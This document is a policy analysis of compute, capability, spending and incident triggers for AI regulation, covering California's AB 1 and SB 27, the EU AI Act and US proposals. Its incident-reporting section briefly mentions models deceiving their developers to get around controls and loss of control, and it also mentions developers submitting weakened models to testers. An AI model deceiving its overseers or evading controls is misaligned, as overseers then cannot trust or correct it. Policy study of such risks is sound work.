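Anthropic had proposed a US threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, and at the end of November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal safety legislation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. In his view, rules meant for the most advanced systems would therefore reach smaller firms and independent developers, who can less easily absorb the cost, and would give established laboratories an advantage.

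The very largest models use roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the proposed threshold, but many other leading models are closer to it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than ten times the threshold, and they may not exceed it at all.

Sacks makes a stronger case about the trend. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $20 million on rented H100s, which a well-funded start-up can afford but most independent developers can't. If hardware keeps improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, the cost will fall to $10 million by mid-2029. By then the threshold could cover many companies whose models are years behind the leaders.

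How much this would burden start-ups depends on whether the law also has a test of the developer's size. A proposal limited to large developers exempts the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect, however cheap a 10^25 run becomes, so his objection applies fully only to a compute threshold used alone. But the exemption also lets a small developer with a secret method escape.

California lawmakers took up the same number a week later. On December 7, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The official summary gives no compute figure, but says that the strongest duties would apply only to developers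 that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. That spending test would replace SB 53's revenue test of $500 million.

AB 1 would also require developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and would expand the definition of such incidents to include ones like the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. Large developers would have state-assigned evaluators working inside the company. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

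Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, describes AB 1 as extending the state's rules to more companies. The bill still covers fewer companies than the governor's advisers had in mind. In November the Governor of California published recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". The recommendations mention no compute threshold, so read literally they would cover a five-person team training with 10^24 FLOP. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan instead describes AB 1 as applying to companies that train the most advanced models.

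The bill has strong backing for one so new. Mowshowitz lists the Assembly's speaker as a co-author and the state's Attorney General as a co-sponsor, and expects it to pass in a similar form after some technical fixes. He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day to slow the leading laboratories.

Congress could still override the state. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it. The FRONTIER Act, which uses a 10^26 threshold, will lapse when the next Congress begins on January 3 unless it passes first.

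### Whether a 10^25 threshold reaches a small developer

AB 1 would cover some small developers. SB 53 does not cover a start-up that spends $60 million a year and trains one model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under AB 1, that start-up would become a frontier developer, with whatever duties the final text gives to developers of every size. The bill's summary describes the incident reports and risk assessments in general terms, and limits the embedded evaluators to large developers. The EU Act has no size test, so it already covers the start-up if it puts the model on the European market. Anthropic's version would exempt the start-up because it is small.

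None of these would cover the developer with 10^24 FLOP and a 100-fold gain, or the small team in the first section's example, which used 5 × 10^24. But a lower threshold increases the gain a developer needs to build a dangerous model without crossing it. In that example, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 raises the gain needed from about threefold to about 30-fold. A small team might find a threefold gain by combining published methods and better data, but a secret 30-fold gain would be larger than almost anything on record.

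That protection is useful but short-lived. If AB 1 passes in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it takes effect on January 1, 2028, almost 13 months after Bauer-Kahan introduced it. At an r of 10, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need slightly less than 10^25 by then.

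## Choosing triggers other than training compute

Even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would soon exceed the compute a dangerous model needs, so a drafter may want some duties to depend on something else. The main candidates are the model's capabilities, the developer's size, incidents, wide use, access to stronger models and the research itself. A trigger meant for small developers has to cover a small team with a large algorithmic gain early enough for officials to act.

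The small team from the first section's example is a good test case. Its 60-fold gain makes a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP dangerous. The training run takes about 145 days on 1,000 H100s and costs about $10 million at the November rental price.

### The EU's power to designate a model

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model has certain capabilities. The EU AI Act has one alongside its compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that standard, and it could do so for a model trained with far less compute than the threshold.

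The European Commission has to consider seven criteria, set out in Springlex's *Annex XIII*. Three concern how the developer built the model: its number of parameters, training data and training compute. The other four are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results in capability tests, its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The capability tests can cover how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. The Commission's preliminary view is that these two factors can be decisive for models behind AI agents.

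Officials first have to learn that the model exists. DATUREX's *Recital 113* (2024) reproduces an explanatory note to the AI Act that provides for models the Commission did not know about or whose developers failed to notify it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to such a model, and the office also does its own monitoring. The panel is still new, and it first met in person on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

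Designation brings the same duties as crossing the threshold, according to the Commission's guidelines (reproduced by PPC Land, 2025). No published decision shows the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP, so nobody knows how long that would take or how much evidence it would need.

The small team's model would probably be capable enough to qualify, because its effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is close to the leading laboratory's 4 × 10^26. But the act covers models on the European market and excludes those that a developer uses only for research before release. The Commission would therefore usually act after release, which is too late if the team has published the weights. The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve, so the same model might no longer qualify two years later.

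### A capability-based definition for the United States

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the American compute threshold with a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would write the definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. A developer can distil or compress a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability, and the proposal responds to the unfairness of putting the two under different rules.

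Under such a definition, the small team's secret method would not exempt it. But the Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to remain limited to relatively few models, and it cites the EU's comparison with the most advanced models as a good example. A drafter worried about small developers would instead need to set the trigger at a fixed level of dangerous ability. The proposal also does not specify who would test a model from an unknown team.

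CAISI would also need clear legal authority, because it sets standards and has no power to regulate. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses how recent Supreme Court decisions constrain agencies. Judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to be explicit when it delegates decisions of major importance. Congress would therefore have to specify what CAISI may decide and how far it may change the definition.

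### Why compute, capability and risk thresholds do different jobs

A capability test doesn't have to replace a compute threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators need thresholds of several kinds because each has its own function:

- **Compute** is only loosely related to risk and should serve as the initial filter, as Heim and Koessler also propose.
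- **Capability** is closer to risk and still fairly practical to test. It should be the main trigger for extra safety measures, including a pause in development.
- **Risk**, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what regulators ultimately care about. In principle it should decide what a developer may do, but estimates for AI are still too unreliable.

Other industries already use risk thresholds. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. To apply such a threshold to an AI model, a developer would have to estimate, for example, how much the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean one additional expected death a year.

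That estimate depends on what the model can do, who can use it, and how well society can defend itself. A model kept in a secure laboratory poses less risk than the same model with its weights published online. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the ways a model could cause harm, and then set the capability threshold where the risk would become too high.

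If regulators test only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, even an excellent capability test would miss a small team's model trained with less. Catching such models requires a much lower threshold or another route to testing, such as the EU's designation power.

The leading laboratories have set capability thresholds for themselves. Koessler and colleagues describe policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under which the company should add safeguards when its models reach certain levels of ability in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks. The small team made no such promise, and SB 53 doesn't require a framework from it.

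Even the large companies can weaken these policies whenever they choose. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contends that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. It adds that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

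### Who would run the tests, and at what cost

A capability trigger only works if somebody tests models before knowing which ones are dangerous, so the developers of many harmless models would have to take part. Defenders of compute thresholds object that only the largest companies could afford this. The chip time, at least, is cheap. Suppose a screening test has 10,000 tasks and the model processes 100,000 tokens on each, or 10^9 tokens in total. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, the test takes

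2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

At 10% of full speed, that is about 170 H100-hours, or $500.

Expert evaluation costs more than the cheap test. Two specialists working for three months at an assumed $25,000 a month each would cost $150,000, or 1.5% of the cost of the small team's training run. Doing the same for each of the 324 models that Epoch AI counted above 10^23 FLOP would cost about $49 million. A regulator could avoid most of that by running the cheap test on every model and having specialists examine only those that score above a set level. Trials that measure how much a model helps human volunteers would cost even more than expert evaluation.

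A harder problem is that developers have a reason to avoid looking for dangerous results if finding one triggers regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball is the critic of compute thresholds from the previous section, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They also point out that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They would still consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, provided lawmakers drafted it cautiously.

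Having the government supply and run the test would reduce the incentive problem. Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons, which a start-up shouldn't have. But the developer could still submit a weakened version of its model, so testers would need a way to confirm they had the real one.

A capability test gives full results only after training, and it would miss any abilities that later fine-tuning or access to tools adds. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's capabilities may sometimes be fundamentally indeterminate while training continues.

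Testing a model partway through training could still give some warning. Halfway through its run, after about ten weeks, the small team would have used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If a saved copy of the model performed like a reference model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, officials could calculate the 60-fold gain ten weeks before the run ended. This test would probably understate the gain, because developers usually make adjustments late in training that improve performance, but even a 30-fold gain would be extraordinary. To get this warning, a legislature would have to require teams well below the present thresholds to test their models during training.

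### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer, rather than the model, the main target of regulation. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024 that beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together, and no compute threshold would account for their combined ability.

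Some dangers don't come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a powerful algorithmic secret from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and American regulators supervise the bank. Drug regulators approve each product separately, but a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change once it is on the market.

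Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Including planned spending lets the rule apply before the money is spent. Legislators can also follow company budgets more easily than training methods. Such a trigger would have covered Anthropic's 2026 models no matter how little compute each one used, a considerable advantage over the current American threshold.

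It would not cover the small team, which spends about $10 million on its run. Even if the run were only a tenth of the team's total costs, that total would be $100 million, a tenth of the sample figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan exempt small companies on purpose. They want to protect experimentation by start-ups, avoid concentrating the market in a few large companies, and save regulators' limited time and expertise for the developers they consider most important.

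They also admit that regulating the largest companies, though still necessary, might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. A second rule for mid-sized companies might work while there were few of them. Restrictions on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using the strongest models.

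Regulating large companies could still prevent one kind of small-team breakthrough. If the team got its 60-fold gain from a method stolen from a leading laboratory, better security there might have prevented it, but security wouldn't help if the team discovered the method itself.

### Revenue and spending tests

Venture capitalists have a different reason for preferring tests of company size. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that compliance costs would hurt start-ups and leave the market to large platforms. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies and stands to profit if they escape regulation.

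Their technical argument is that training costs are hard to assign, because one company may train a base model, another may fine-tune it, and a third may distil the result. They estimate that the final run for one distilled DeepSeek model, based on Meta's Llama, cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. They also estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost of developing a model comes before the final run. A $10 million run could therefore belong to a $100 million project, so it matters a great deal which costs are counted.

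Revenue is easier to establish, and a company with high revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors. But revenue measures commercial success, which has little to do with danger. Appenzeller and Perault say the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal would separate large companies from small ones, but when they published their post in May 2025, it would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic. They criticise a Colorado proposal because its $5 million threshold would catch many start-ups, though even that would miss a team that has not yet sold anything.

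A revenue test also applies too late, because the small team has no revenue while it trains its model and may never have any if it never sells access. A spending test can apply sooner. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would cover developers that spend at least $100 million in a year, with at least $5 million on one model. The small team's run easily passes $5 million, but the team reaches $100 million only if its experiments and other costs count and total about nine times the cost of the run.

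Compute thresholds already exempt most small developers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this as one of their advantages. Adding a revenue or spending test gives those developers a second exemption.

Legislators can easily confuse a small company with a small training run, as happened in California. Governor Newsom complained in his 2024 veto message that SB 1047 did not protect against risks from small developers, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. The bill's author responded in SB 53 by requiring transparency reports from all frontier developers, not just large ones. This requirement covered companies with little revenue, but only if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

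### SB 27 and limits on the largest laboratories

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a spending test with a compute threshold. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors.

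From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of computing power that these developers can spend on frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to speed up that research, though they could sell access to the model in the meantime. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the length of the delay. From July 2027, the state's emergency office could impose further limits on the pace of progress.

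Becker wants to slow a race among the leading companies. White quotes him in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* as saying that the competition is "fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". Mowshowitz approves of the fact that the meaningful restrictions in SB 27 and AB 1 apply only to frontier laboratories, because this answers the complaint that regulation protects those laboratories from competition.

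A developer must meet both parts of SB 27's definition to be covered. The small team meets neither, so replacing "and" with "or" would cover more mid-sized companies but still not this team.

Lifland and colleagues' main objection to the bill concerns algorithmic progress inside the large companies. The delay applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and they think a new model trained with less compute could probably beat the older, larger models that would be available after a delay of several months. A laboratory could therefore avoid much of the delay by using smaller models for its research. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

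They also worry that large developers will outsource research to start-ups, which could use the newest models without a delay. Even without outsourcing, the lack of a delay would help a small team with its own ideas. The team could buy access to a laboratory's best model and use it for AI research on the day of release, while the laboratory itself had to wait. SB 27 would therefore shorten the largest developers' head start, which is one of the main protections against surprises from smaller ones.

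That may be an acceptable drawback of slowing the laboratories most likely to build something dangerous first. But a legislature that passed such a bill would have more reason than it has now to watch smaller developers.

### Duties that follow an incident or wide use

A law can impose duties on small developers only after something goes wrong. A developer with no incidents has nothing to report, so a legislature could apply an incident-reporting duty to every developer without much harm to start-ups.

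Current proposals still use training compute to decide which developers they cover. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, counts four kinds of reportable incident in the bill, three of which require no injury or damage: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. Requiring reports of these incidents gives officials a better chance of a warning than waiting for deaths would. But the bill places the duty on frontier developers, so a small team below its compute threshold wouldn't have to report even if all three happened.

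Extending the duty to everyone would cover the team, provided that it noticed the incident and reported it honestly. Victims' reports are a useful check because victims can report an attack without knowing the attacker's training compute. Hugging Face, for example, announced the break-in at its own company. A reporting channel for victims would work for developers of any size.

General law also applies after an incident. White reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over claims that it failed to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face. In Europe, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes lab incidents as the first test of the AI Act's enforcement. A lawsuit doesn't depend on a compute threshold, but it is a weak deterrent for a team with $10 million whose model could do $1 billion of damage, because the team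 could pay at most 1% of the damages.

Incident triggers may act too late, because the first serious incident might be the catastrophe. They work best for dangers that usually produce smaller accidents first, such as hacking by AI agents. A group that uses a model to design a pathogen might give no such warning.

Wide use is another possible trigger. Under Annex XIII, the EU presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A user count makes sense for failures that spread through many businesses at once, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which may need only one user. A small team could give its model to a dozen people, or publish the weights without registering anyone. Officials would also get no warning from this trigger before release, because users arrive only afterward.

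### Rules on access to stronger models

Many small developers depend on a larger company's model, which they distil or use as a research assistant. A law could require companies that sell access to their strongest models to identify large customers, watch for signs of distillation and restrict automated AI research. These rules could apply before a small developer begins training, and the burden of compliance would fall on companies with the resources to handle it.

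Distillation is hard to spot when customers try to hide it. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples would total 4 billion tokens, at the 5,000 tokens per example assumed earlier. Spread across 1,000 accounts and 100 days, that is 40,000 tokens per account per day, which a programmer with an AI coding agent could easily exceed. Automated research would look even more like ordinary programming.

Open-weight models further weaken access controls, because a team can wait for open models to match the best closed ones. If open models are six months behind, the controls delay that team by about six months. They don't affect a team that discovers its method without help from another model.

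### Limits on research

The most direct way to prevent a sudden algorithmic gain is to stop the research that could lead to one. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict both large training runs and research into more capable and efficient AI algorithms. Research restrictions are in principle the earliest trigger, because they apply before the small team has found its method.

California legislators have also proposed a narrower version of the idea. The bills introduced on December 7 would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 27 also limits research, but only at the largest companies.

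A trigger that covered small experiments would be hard to enforce. Barnett estimates that the published experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of full speed could repeat them in 28 hours, for about $80 at the November price. Failed attempts and salaries would add to that, but no government can inspect every computer that could run experiments this small.

Legislators would also have to describe what they were banning. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would be hard to specify in advance which algorithms are dangerous, and that trying to could reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. A vague ban would protect those secrets but leave researchers unsure what was legal.

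Free inquiry is also at risk. An efficiency improvement that lets a small team build a dangerous model also makes medical and scientific models cheaper, and much of the research takes place at universities that publish their results. American governments have occasionally restricted dangerous knowledge. In 1979 a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

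A narrow duty to report an exceptional gain confidentially would be easier to justify than a ban. A developer that found a method at least ten times as efficient as the published ones would have to tell an official before using it in a large training run. Most researchers would never have anything to report. Officials would still depend on the developer's honesty, but an employee who knew of an unreported result would have a clear violation to report.

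### Combining several triggers

The table applies the test to the small team with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and a 60-fold gain.

| Trigger | Would it reach the team? | Earliest warning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Usually after release | Private models and those behind the frontier |
| Compulsory capability tests at a low compute threshold | Yes, if officials know about the run | Partway through training | Hidden runs and weakened test copies |
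| Research spending above $1 billion | No | Before training, for large companies | Every small developer |
| Revenue | No | After sales begin | Anyone without a successful product |
| SB 27's combined test | No | Before training, for the largest companies | Anyone below either line |
| Incident reports from all developers | Yes | After a first incident | A catastrophe without smaller accidents first |
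| Wide use | Only if the model becomes popular | After release | Misuse by a few people |
| Rules on access to stronger models | Only if the team relies on one | Before training | Independent discoveries and open-weight models |
| Limits on research | Yes, in principle | Before the discovery | Secret work on a few chips |

No trigger in the table is both early and reliable, so a drafter would have to combine several. One possible law would have four parts:

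1. Cloud companies report any customer that books more than 10^24 FLOP of computing within a year.
2. If the customer is training a general-purpose model, it takes a government-run screening test halfway through training and again at the end.
3. A score above a fixed level of dangerous ability brings specialist testing, security requirements and a delay before release, whatever the developer's size.
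4. Every AI developer has to report serious incidents, and every employee who reports a danger has legal protection.

The small team books 1,000 H100s for 145 days, so the cloud company reports the booking before training begins. Officials then know only that the team plans a fairly large run. After about ten weeks, the screening test shows that the unfinished model performs far better than its compute would suggest. Officials have another ten weeks to send in specialists and check the team's security before the model is complete. Under the American threshold of 10^26 operations, they would have received no notice.

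Other reported customers that run finished models would only have to confirm that they do so. Those training ordinary models would pay about $500 in chip time for each automated test. The large laboratories would remain under their own, stricter rules.

Like any rule based on cloud records, this law would miss a team that owned its chips. At the 2025 price, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, three times the rent for the run. That would deter some teams, but not a well-funded one. A team could also avoid detection by renting abroad or splitting its bookings. A team that stayed below 10^24 FLOP would not need to hide its run, but in the invented example it would need an algorithmic gain of at least 300-fold to reach the danger level.

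Detecting a gain depends on both finding the team and testing its model properly, so better tests can't make up for failing to find the developer. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose there is a 60% chance that cloud reports include the team and an 80% chance that the test then reveals the gain, which gives a 48% chance of detection. If an employee would independently come forward in 20% of cases, the total rises to 58%. Requiring reports from chip owners as well might raise the chance of finding the team to 90%, which would bring the total to 78%.

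Even if every cloud company reported honestly, the law would miss a team that fine-tuned an open-weight model with 10^22 FLOP or trained a small biological model. A general screening test wouldn't apply to the biological model anyway. If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip could be enough for a new kind of AI, officials would probably learn of it only from an employee or an incident.
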